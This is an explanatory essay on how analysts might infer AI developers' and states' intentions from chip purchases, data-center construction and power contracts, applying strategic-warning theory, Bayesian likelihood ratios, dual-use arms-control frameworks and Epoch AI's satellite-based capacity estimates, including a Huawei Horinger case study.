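# Inferring AI developers' and states' intentions from compute and infrastructure buildup

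## How warning analysts read preparations

Large undertakings usually require preparation, and outsiders can often see part of it. An observer can try to infer what a government or company intends from what it buys, builds and moves. Military intelligence services developed this into a discipline after the Second World War. People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), where the visible preparations are purchases of specialized chips, large new data centers, contracts for electricity, hiring and tighter security. Governments want to know each other's plans, and many people want to know those of a few AI companies.

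The vocabulary comes from military use. Strategic warning is intelligence work that tries to tell a government, early enough to matter, that an adversary will probably take hostile action. A classic account is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the shortened public version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980. She distinguishes it from tactical warning, which comes from a radar screen or a front-line commander once the attacking forces are moving. Strategic warning can come weeks or months earlier and does not imply that an attack is close. It is always a judgment of probability, a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late."

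### Indicators

An indicator, in Grabo's usage, is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Analysts list these steps in advance so they know what to watch for. An indication is information that the adversary is, or may be, taking one of them. US agencies began compiling these lists in about 1948, drawing on general logic and history, what they knew of a country's military doctrine, and how that country had behaved in its latest real crisis. The lists grew long, but even a major crisis might involve only a small fraction of the items, and intelligence collectors would detect even fewer. Grabo says bluntly that ticking off items has never produced a warning. The compilers also dropped some preparations that happen so far ahead of any war that their bearing on it is doubtful, such as, in Grabo's example, the start of a program to build large numbers of submarines.

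Warning analysts study preparations because they almost never see an adversary's leaders make a decision. A microphone in the leaders' conference room would make most of the analysts' other work unnecessary. Without one, they have to deduce what the leaders have decided from what the leaders' subordinates are doing.

An old military precept is to estimate what the enemy can do, not what he intends to do. Grabo accepts this for a field commander, who must be ready for whatever the opposing force can do, but she thinks it is wrong for a national government, partly because capabilities can be hard to measure and intentions are sometimes plain. In the 1950s US intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces while underestimating Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more. During the Vietnam War there was little doubt that North Vietnam meant to keep supplying its units through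 Laos, but the quantity getting through was very hard to estimate.

Her main argument, though, is that states do not ordinarily pay for a great buildup of combat power unless they expect to use it. Calling up half a million reservists disrupts an economy, and a government that only wants to bluff can do so more cheaply. So an extraordinary buildup is often, in her words, "the single most important and valid indication of intent."

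This is a good argument, but it establishes less than it first seems to. Grabo herself allows that a state may make expensive preparations for defense, because it fears attack or expects a war it does not want. Leaders can also change their minds, or get what they want by negotiation. The expense shows that leaders take the matter seriously and have decided something, but analysts have to infer what they decided from the details of the preparations.

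The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 shows how supply preparations can reveal intentions more clearly than troop movements. Soviet units had stood near the Czechoslovak border since May, and more moved up in July. An observer could just about explain the divisions as pressure on a wayward ally, but the supply effort was harder to explain that way. The Soviet army took trucks and their drivers out of the civilian economy during the harvest, when farms needed them most, and used them to shuttle supplies to forward bases. Moscow called this a "rear services exercise." Grabo argues that it looked nothing like an exercise and that only an actual invasion required it. Yet much current intelligence reporting repeated the Soviet description as fact. Most of the combat forces were in place by about August 1. When a few days passed without an attack, concern in Washington eased, even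 though the supply buildup was continuing. The troops crossed the border on the night of August 20.

Whether this was a failure of warning depends partly on the definition. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure, and 1968 belongs somewhere in the middle because the evidence was plentiful and some analysts read it correctly, but several important pieces apparently never reached senior officials.

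Grabo tells the story afterward and as a partisan. She sided with the warning analysts, who had argued for years with colleagues who wanted firmer proof before they would report that a unit had moved. She also prefers to learn indicators from crises that ended in war, since after a crisis that passed without war nobody can be sure which moves were real preparations. That is reasonable, but a list built that way records what happens before wars and is much weaker on how often the same things happen and no war follows. It will help more against misses (failing to infer a threatening aim that is present) than against false alarms (inferring one that is absent).

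Her partial remedy is to ask how often each step has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. Full national mobilization almost never has, while an increase in troop trains is less rare.

Even a well-chosen list of warning indicators can fail if the observer misunderstands what the other side would count as success. Israel discounted the possibility of an Egyptian attack in 1973 largely because Egypt could not win the war. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had correctly judged that an attack could get him the political result he wanted even if it failed militarily.

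### Diagnosticity

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) puts the question about rarity in a more general form. The book collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986 for internal use at the CIA, turning research in cognitive psychology into advice for analysts. Its most relevant idea here is diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from its rivals. A high temperature shows that a patient is sick, but it is little help in deciding which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause fever.

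Heuer thought analysts tended to pick the explanation that seemed most likely, look for evidence that supported it, and stop once they had found plenty, even though most of that evidence would have supported the other explanations equally well. His remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a table with the explanations across the top and the items of evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item at a time and asks how consistent it is with each explanation. An item that fits all of them has no diagnostic value and is removed. The analyst then reads down the columns and tries to reject explanations using evidence that contradicts them. The analyst doesn't simply choose the explanation with the most support, because almost any reasonable explanation is consistent with a long list of evidence. A refinement replaces the pluses and minuses in the table with the probability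 of seeing each item if a given explanation were true. Dividing an item's probability under one explanation by its probability under another gives a likelihood ratio.

The divisions on the Czechoslovak border were modest evidence of a planned invasion, because they would have been there whether the aim was to invade or only to apply pressure. The requisitioned trucks were strong evidence, if Grabo is right that pressure alone would not have required them.

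Two more of Heuer's rules apply to studying a secretive builder. Analysts should ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true, and treat its absence as evidence against the explanation, provided they had some chance of seeing it. They should also distinguish an explanation that evidence has disproved from one that merely lacks evidence. Heuer's example is deception. A competent deceiver leaves few traces, so finding none after a casual look is no reason to reject the possibility. This second rule is sound, but an analyst who follows it can never fully dismiss the suspicion of a hidden purpose, and needs some other basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

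### What leaders and agencies actually look at

Whereas Heuer advises people on how to weigh evidence, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies actually used to judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, on three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union during the collapse of détente (1977–80), the second Reagan administration's view of it toward the end of the Cold War (1985–88), and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the years before the Second World War. In each case she tracked whether observers thought the adversary was expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo, when they changed their minds, and what reasons they gave at the time.

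Yarhi-Milo compared three theses. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer an adversary's intentions from its armed strength, especially changes in it. According to the behavior thesis, they look instead at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one, or signing an arms control treaty. Cost matters to both theses because states with good or bad intentions can equally take actions that cost nothing. The third, her own selective attention thesis, holds that the evidence people find credible depends on who they are. Leaders rely on their prior expectations, their own theories of how states behave, and vivid information, especially their impressions of other leaders they meet in person. Intelligence agencies rely on what they are good at measuring, usually weapons.

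The third thesis did best, and Carter's advisers illustrate it most clearly. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, concluded during 1978 that Soviet interventions in Africa were part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought they were opportunistic, and he still saw opportunism after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion did change Carter's mind, partly because he took it as a personal betrayal by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, whom he had met six months earlier. Officials in Washington generally agreed that a Soviet military buildup was under way throughout this period and was tilting the balance. None of the three men cited it to explain his view of Soviet political intentions, though it would have helped Brzezinski's case.

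The analysts who wrote the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates started instead from missiles and forces, and the agencies that rated Soviet power higher also rated Soviet aims as more aggressive. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. They pointed to the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms, and Reagan had also come to like and trust Gorbachev over four summits. The agencies, still watching Soviet forces modernize, did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defense secretary for most of this time, never revised his assessment.

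In Britain, Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938 with the impression of a man who would keep his word. The military Chiefs of Staff counted. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. (The British case is weaker evidence about agencies, as Yarhi-Milo points out, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.)

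She deliberately does not ask who was right, so her findings cannot show whether counting weapons works better than reading faces. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them." Her findings cover only Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, but they do show that competent observers can read the same buildup differently. They also reveal circular reasoning that should concern anyone who relies on counts of weapons. US estimates of Soviet capabilities rested partly on assumptions about Soviet intentions, and analysts then used those estimates to infer the intentions.

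### Compute and the three explanations

Analysts of an AI buildup can count chips and the buildings that hold them. Modern AI systems run on specialized chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute means the processing capacity of those chips, or the total number of operations they perform. Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by having the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, which can take months for a large model. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. Both happen in data centers, which house the computing equipment and its power supply and cooling. People often state a data center's size as its IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Someone who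 can see only the building and its power line cannot tell from those alone whether the chips are being used for training or inference.

When a company or a state builds a very large data center, there are broadly three explanations to compare. The first is commercial service, in which the builder wants to run and sell existing kinds of AI or cloud computing. The second is frontier development, in which it wants to produce models that match or surpass the current best. The third is a dangerous project, in which it wants capabilities that rivals or the public would treat as a grave threat, such as ones meant to secure a decisive military advantage.

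The last of these depends partly on the observer. Many developers hope to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and some talk of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. A company may regard this work as merely frontier development. A rival government that agrees on all the facts but expects the first owner of a superintelligence to dominate everyone else could reasonably classify the same program as dangerous.

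More than one explanation can be true at once. A company might train a new model in a data center one season, sell access to it from the same building the next, and have a defense ministry among its customers throughout. Heuer's table works best when the explanations exclude one another, so analysts should use it carefully here. Evidence of paying customers makes commercial service more likely but barely changes the likelihood of the other two explanations. It is often more useful to ask how much of the capacity serves each purpose, and whether some part of the buildup makes sense only if a dangerous project exists.

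The leading AI companies announce their frontier aims openly. OpenAI's stated mission, for instance, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It is already public knowledge that such a company wants to build better models than anyone has now. Its buildup might still reveal when it expects to have them, on what scale, and how it will divide its compute between making models and selling them. With a state, the aim itself may be in doubt. A government that buys chips and builds data centers may want a domestic cloud industry, a model that does not depend on foreign suppliers, or a military advantage it does not intend to announce, and its public statements may be the same in each case.

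## How much a preparation with many uses can show

Suppose a government whose aims are unclear starts building a very large data center. An observer who already had some opinion about that government has to decide how far to revise it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest to use with odds instead of percentages (a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9):

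posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the observer gave to an explanation before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the observer's probability for the explanation unchanged.

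### A worked example

Here is an example with invented numbers. The observer starts by giving a 10% probability to the explanation that the government is running a dangerous project. If the project exists, the government will almost certainly need a large data center, so the probability of seeing one is 0.95. But it might well build one anyway, for cloud services or ordinary model development, so the probability of seeing one without the project is 0.80. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 1.19 gives a posterior probability of 11.7%. The observer has watched an enormous building go up and has learned almost nothing about the dangerous project. (Finding no data center would be more informative, if the observer had a good chance of seeing one.)

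Now suppose the observer finds a rarer sign, which has a probability of 0.30 if the project exists and 0.02 if it doesn't. The ratio is 15, and the probability of a dangerous project rises from 10% to 62.5%. Most dangerous projects would not show this sign, but it is strong evidence when it appears because innocent builders hardly ever show it.

A few weak signs together are still weak evidence. Three independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.19, raise the probability from 10% to only 15.7%. About sixteen such signs would match the single rare one.

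Even that is generous, because the signs of a buildup are seldom independent. Signs are independent if, once an observer knows whether a dangerous project exists, seeing one does not change how likely the others are. But anyone who decides to build a large data center has to buy chips and find electricity for it, whatever its purpose. Once the observer has seen the building, the probability of a chip order is perhaps 0.99 if there is a dangerous project and 0.98 if there isn't, and the same goes for a power contract. Seeing both raises the probability of a dangerous project only from 11.7% to 11.9%, even though the building, the chip order and the power contract may appear as three separate news stories.

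Dependence between observations can also make them stronger evidence together than they would be if they were independent. Large data centers are common, and so are organizations without computing customers, but a large data center without customers would be odd. An observer should therefore estimate how likely the whole combination is under each explanation, and not just multiply the likelihood ratios for its parts.

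The 0.02 is the least well-supported number in the example. If innocent builders show the rare sign 5% of the time instead of 2%, the posterior falls from 62.5% to 40%, and at 10% it falls to 25%. Military analysts could estimate such rates from past wars and crises, though Grabo's indicator lists gave poor coverage of crises that passed without war. Observers of AI have no comparable record of exposed dangerous projects.

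The rates also depend on who is building. The probability that a country would build a large data center even without a dangerous project might be 0.80 for a rich country with a big cloud industry, but 0.10 for a country with few customers and no such industry. For the second country, the ratio would be 9.5, and the same data center would raise the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to 51%.

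Weak evidence also does little to settle arguments. With a likelihood ratio of 1.19, an observer who starts at 1% ends at 1.2%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 54%. Both have updated correctly but still disagree about as much as before. This may partly explain why Carter's advisers could watch the same Soviet actions for years and keep their different views of Soviet aims.

### Comparing data centers with military preparations

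Military preparations are the strongest evidence of intent when they break with a known routine, cost a lot, have few other uses, are hard to undo and come shortly before the hostile act. A government without hostile intent is less likely to take a step with any of these features. The Soviet army's diversion of trucks from the 1968 harvest fit all five criteria well.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. As Quek recounts in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), this was one of the key reports that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Extra hospital beds do little to help a country win a war, so a government clears them mainly because it thinks it may soon need them.

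AI buildup does much worse on most of these tests. It is expensive, but a builder may expect to earn the money back, which changes what an observer can infer from the expense. It also hardly ever breaks with routine, because rapid growth is normal. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) reports that the compute developers used to train the most advanced models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. At that rate, compute grows more than fivefold in two years, so a training run can set a record and still be on trend. An observer looking for a departure from routine has to compare a builder with the trend or with that builder's own habits.

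The chips also have many uses, so a state has many plausible reasons to buy them. Hickey lists smartphones, gaming and finance among the civilian uses of semiconductors generally, and points out that compute bought for climate modeling could also run simulations for military planning. He finds a partial distinction in the type of chip. He expects armed forces to use older types in battlefield equipment, which usually has to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast. But chip type doesn't help identify military research or the processing of intelligence data, which can run on the same chips that companies buy.

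Reversibility is harder to judge. A data center is not easily unbuilt, but its operator can change what the chips are doing. The builder has therefore committed to having a lot of compute but not to any purpose for it. By contrast, the Soviet army could not have used its summer of truck deliveries for something else if the invasion had been called off.

Building a data center is the part of an AI project that outsiders can watch most easily, but it is also the part farthest from anything they fear. Construction starts long before anyone trains a model there, and many decisions separate a trained model from a hostile act. The military lists exclude the start of a submarine program for much the same reason. The later steps in an AI project may be quick and hard to see, since they consist largely of adapting software.

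The logic of military warning carries over to AI, since Bayes' rule works the same way for chips as for tanks. An observer who applies it properly should conclude that the size of a buildup alone is weak evidence of a dangerous project. To infer one, the observer would need to see a step like the trucks, which makes sense for a dangerous project and very little sense otherwise.

### Distinguishability and integration

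Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem with many older technologies. Almost everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that their success depends partly on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is pursuing a military or a civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

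- Physical properties. A battleship has heavy armor and large guns, and a cargo ship does not.
- The development process. Some military and civilian products come from separate production lines, while others share the same machines. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate general machinery from machinery built specially for war material. Many machines could do both, and the firm Rhein-Metall managed to make artillery under the guise of railway work.
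- Doctrine and deployment, meaning how and where the owner uses the technology.
- The speed of conversion. If turning a civilian product into a military one takes a long time, outsiders have longer to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many tasks the technology performs and on how cheaply an owner can add more of it. Nuclear technology has low integration because it has few uses beyond bombs and electricity. Drones have high integration. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector checking one use of it can learn about everything else.

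Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. They counted 29 cases because a few technologies changed over time.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States can often rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections. |
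| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement may need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. This is the "dead zone." |

A technology is in the dead zone when outsiders would have to inspect it closely to tell what a state is doing, but such an inspection would reveal too much. States reached almost no agreements on the five technologies in this zone. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious problems with verification.

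The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its nuclear missiles. American negotiators who wanted a freeze on missiles in 1964 therefore asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known pads. US intelligence could now tell them apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets and their deployment had a separate effect.

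Their theory is about whether states can make agreements and doesn't directly address how well an outsider can infer a state's intentions, but it connects closely to Bayes' rule. When distinguishability is low, an outsider would see much the same thing whether the purpose was military or civilian, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. High integration tends to make intentions even harder to infer, because a widely useful technology gives everyone more innocent reasons to own it.

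Volpe had earlier worked on the same problem for nuclear programs alone. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations also brings its owner closer to a bomb, but some of these programs alarm other countries far more than others do. Volpe attributes the difference to how much a technology helps its owner make weapons, combined with how well outsiders can tell energy programs from weapons programs. Even a peaceful program may start an arms race if outsiders can't tell what it is for, but a country may be able to build up its nuclear industry without frightening its rivals if they can. It can make its purpose easier to judge by limiting its capacity and accepting inspections, or by staying dependent on foreign suppliers.

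If peaceful and military programs look the same, a new enrichment plant should barely change a rival's estimate of what the owner wants. It does change what the owner could do, and the rival may have good reason to worry about that, especially if a mistake could be fatal. But it would be wrong to infer a hostile aim from the plant, and the same is true of a data center.

### Where AI chips and data centers fit

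AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and weapon platforms, and left out components and the means of production. In an appendix, they quickly rated some of the technologies they had excluded, and judged both semiconductors and high-performance computers to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They warn against treating the lack of treaties on such technologies as support for their theory, since states would gain little from limiting them anyway.

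They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, with any sign of military use hidden in the code. In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, and argue that AI could let an owner convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense research group, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped by treaty, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. If that is right, counting a country's chips measures its industrial strength but gives little evidence of how the country will use it.

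There is a case for putting data centers somewhere better than the dead zone. A large cluster of AI chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and networking, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places frontier compute between missile silos, which are large and stay put, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Hickey, who extended Vaynman and Volpe's scheme to the stages of AI development, rates compute as low to medium in distinguishability. That is still better than training data, which he rates low, and algorithms, which he rates very low. (He rates military hardware that uses AI as high.)

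The comparison with nuclear technology also looks mixed. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors could keep accounts of advanced AI chips much as they do of uranium. But making weapons-grade uranium in centrifuges scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and a data center has no obvious equivalent.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing being able to see an installation with being able to tell what it is for. Vaynman and Volpe themselves rate nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, even though its plants are fairly easy to find, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Most of the arguments in favor of data centers are about seeing them, and even Daley concedes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and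 military programs. Large data centers are therefore like nuclear plants in being easy to find and hard to interpret, but they have many more innocent uses.

How much a buildup shows also depends on which explanations an observer is trying to tell apart. A very large cluster of the latest chips may be useful evidence that its owner is attempting frontier development and not just running small existing models. Hickey thinks that a state which buys many leading-edge chips and hires people to use them may be signaling such an attempt, but he also expects data centers to do most inference, so a cluster's size isn't proof. The cluster is much weaker evidence for deciding between frontier development and a dangerous project, because both would use the same hardware.

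Governments could choose to make military computing easier to distinguish from civilian computing. The Soviet Union and the United States put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also happened to make the missiles easier to identify. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that militaries could run their AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or mark it with a digital watermark. They want a cartel of leading states and companies to set such rules. If most military users complied, outsiders would have less reason to suspect ordinary data centers. But a government with a secret project would have a strong reason to leave the mark off, so the scheme would be most useful for identifying activities that a state was willing to let others recognize.

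### Costly signals and profitable investments

An expensive preparation seems more informative than a statement, which anyone can make at little expense. Political scientists have studied this idea mainly for deliberate signals, such as one government's attempts to convince another that it will fight. A signal is credible if a determined government would send it and a bluffing one would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send such a signal. A government can sink costs by doing something expensive at the time, such as mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat so that its own citizens will punish it for backing down. Sunk costs are gone whatever happens next, while a government that ties its hands suffers only if it breaks its word.

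This reasoning applies even if the builder isn't trying to signal anything. Suppose a data center costs C to build and the builder expects to earn R from selling its services. Let V be the value the builder places on everything else it might get, such as military strength, prestige or independence from foreign suppliers. A rational builder goes ahead if R + V is greater than C. An observer who sees construction begin can therefore conclude only that V is greater than C − R.

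Suppose, again with invented figures, that the data center costs $10 billion. If the builder expects to earn $12 billion, it would go ahead even if V were zero, so the observer learns only that it expects a profit. If the builder expects to earn only $4 billion and builds anyway, V must be worth more than $6 billion to it, and the observer has some reason to ask what V is. The observer learns about V from the loss the builder expects before counting V, which may have little to do with the headline price.

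A profitable investment is weak evidence of any motive except expected profit. A loss can also mislead, because the relevant figure is the revenue the builder expected when it decided to invest, and outsiders usually have to guess it. A company that was too optimistic about its customers can look just like one with a hidden purpose. A government may also accept a loss for reasons unrelated to weapons.

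Quek extends Fearon's scheme by adding installment costs, which the signaler will bear in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can offset later by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. They are more useful if there is a war, so a government that expects to fight has more reason to build them. A data center also costs money now and may earn it back later, but it can do so through ordinary sales whether or not its owner has a dangerous aim. The repayment therefore doesn't help distinguish owners who have such an aim from those who don't.

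Quek also tested how people react to these costs, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory and learned that its signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. A high cost made the threat more credible under all four mechanisms, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. The scenarios were highly simplified, and Quek told participants exactly when the country could recover its money. Someone reading about a data center usually sees the price but not the expected revenue. If people also respond to large costs outside the laboratory, they may give the price too much weight.

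Builders might instead use costly signals to show that their aims are harmless. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of several kinds of costly signal. A public commitment to test models ties the builder's hands, and spending on large testing facilities is a sunk cost. Keeping accounts of how a data center uses its AI chips is an installment cost, because the builder has to keep paying for it.

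*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such signals may fail when the stakes are very high. It considers a United States that might acquire AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, and that wants to convince them it would not threaten their survival. Spending money on reassurance would not work, because an aggressive government would gain at least as much as a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it had the advantage, so it would spend as much. Installment costs have the same weakness. Public promises may not help much either, since a state that had outgrown its rivals would have little to fear from their disapproval, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary.

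That seems right about the costs as signals, but it may understate the value of chip accounting. Reliable records would be useful even if keeping them cost nothing, because they could show an outsider what the chips had been doing. Patell and Guest are also less pessimistic about a more realistic case, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get it. In that case, even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from attacking.

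The hardest problem Patell and Guest raise, which they call the type shift problem, is that a builder's aims can change, even if an observer knows its present aims perfectly. Officials leave office or change their minds, and a government that sincerely does not want to dominate others today might want to once it could. The problem is worse for data centers than for an army massing at a border, because much more time may pass, and many more decisions may follow, before anyone finds out what the builder does with its new capabilities.

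## Data-center construction and power contracts

An observer can't spot a step as odd as the Soviet army's trucks without first knowing how big data centers usually are, how quickly they are built and who uses them. Much of this information is public. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, maintains an open database of large AI data centers. In early December 2026 it covered 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would supply about a million American homes.

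### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute's researchers find and measure data centers. They usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story, another database or a social media post, and then have to locate it. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

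From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images arrive every few days and are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels covering 30 centimeters or less.

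Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute, a US builder normally needs an air-quality permit for them. The permit lists at least the number of generators and how powerful they are. Builders often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined capacity is a rough guide to how much power the site needs. This guide is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI data centers now have much less backup than they would need to run the whole site.

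Cooling equipment is the main route to a power estimate. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site needs cooling roughly in proportion to its computing equipment. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the researchers built a model that estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

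IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. The researchers assume 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have evidence of a different value.

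A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the amount of water the towers can handle, which works out to about 212 MW. This close match tests the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but not its estimate of how much computing hardware that cooling supports.

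The overall error is larger. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate. When the researchers could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, they had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so it may do worse at a new site. They say an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. They can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

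The next step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead, often about 1.74, covers the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. The researchers sometimes know which chips a site has, but more often they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would match the site's peak performance.

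If a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each, it would hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site would have the equivalent of 144,000 H100s, or between 103,000 and 201,000 if the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. But if the chips were actually H100s, which draw 700 watts, the site would have only 82,000. Misidentifying the chip can therefore cause a larger error than misestimating the power. Because chips differ in how much compute they provide per watt, the site with the most power doesn't necessarily have the most compute. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first by IT power, at 1,037 MW, but third by compute. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, ranks first by compute with 946 MW.

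Epoch AI assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. Its projections are much less certain for buildings that nobody has started. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the compute at one Omaha campus will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. The growth depends on two more buildings, whose plots were empty in May 2026. The researchers expected the buildings because Google had cleared enough land for them, and they estimated the first one's opening date by assuming it would take as long as the previous building.

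Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five US sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. By December, according to Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had passed 1 GW. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia (which Epoch AI had called borderline) apparently had not. That is a fair record for an industry whose plans change so often, but projections for 2028 deserve less trust.

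### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data-center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from satellite images and public documents.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, so Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment to infer which ones held AI chips. Roofs in the West and South zones carried many cooling towers. In the North zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no cooling that they could make out. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so they ruled out the North zone as a likely location for powerful AI chips. Using the cooling model, they estimated that the four remaining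 buildings that appeared complete had a total IT power of 286 MW.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts," which appear around moving objects because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. For the fourth building, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's entry in the database, relies on a local government notice that the builder had filed its completion paperwork around September 23, 2026. Adding three months for server installation gives an estimated opening date in late December.

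The 286 MW figure is an upper estimate that assumes the buildings are full of equipment. Operators reportedly use only about 76% of the available racks across the wider Horinger development area. Applying that share to the four buildings lowers the estimate to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW was operating in November.

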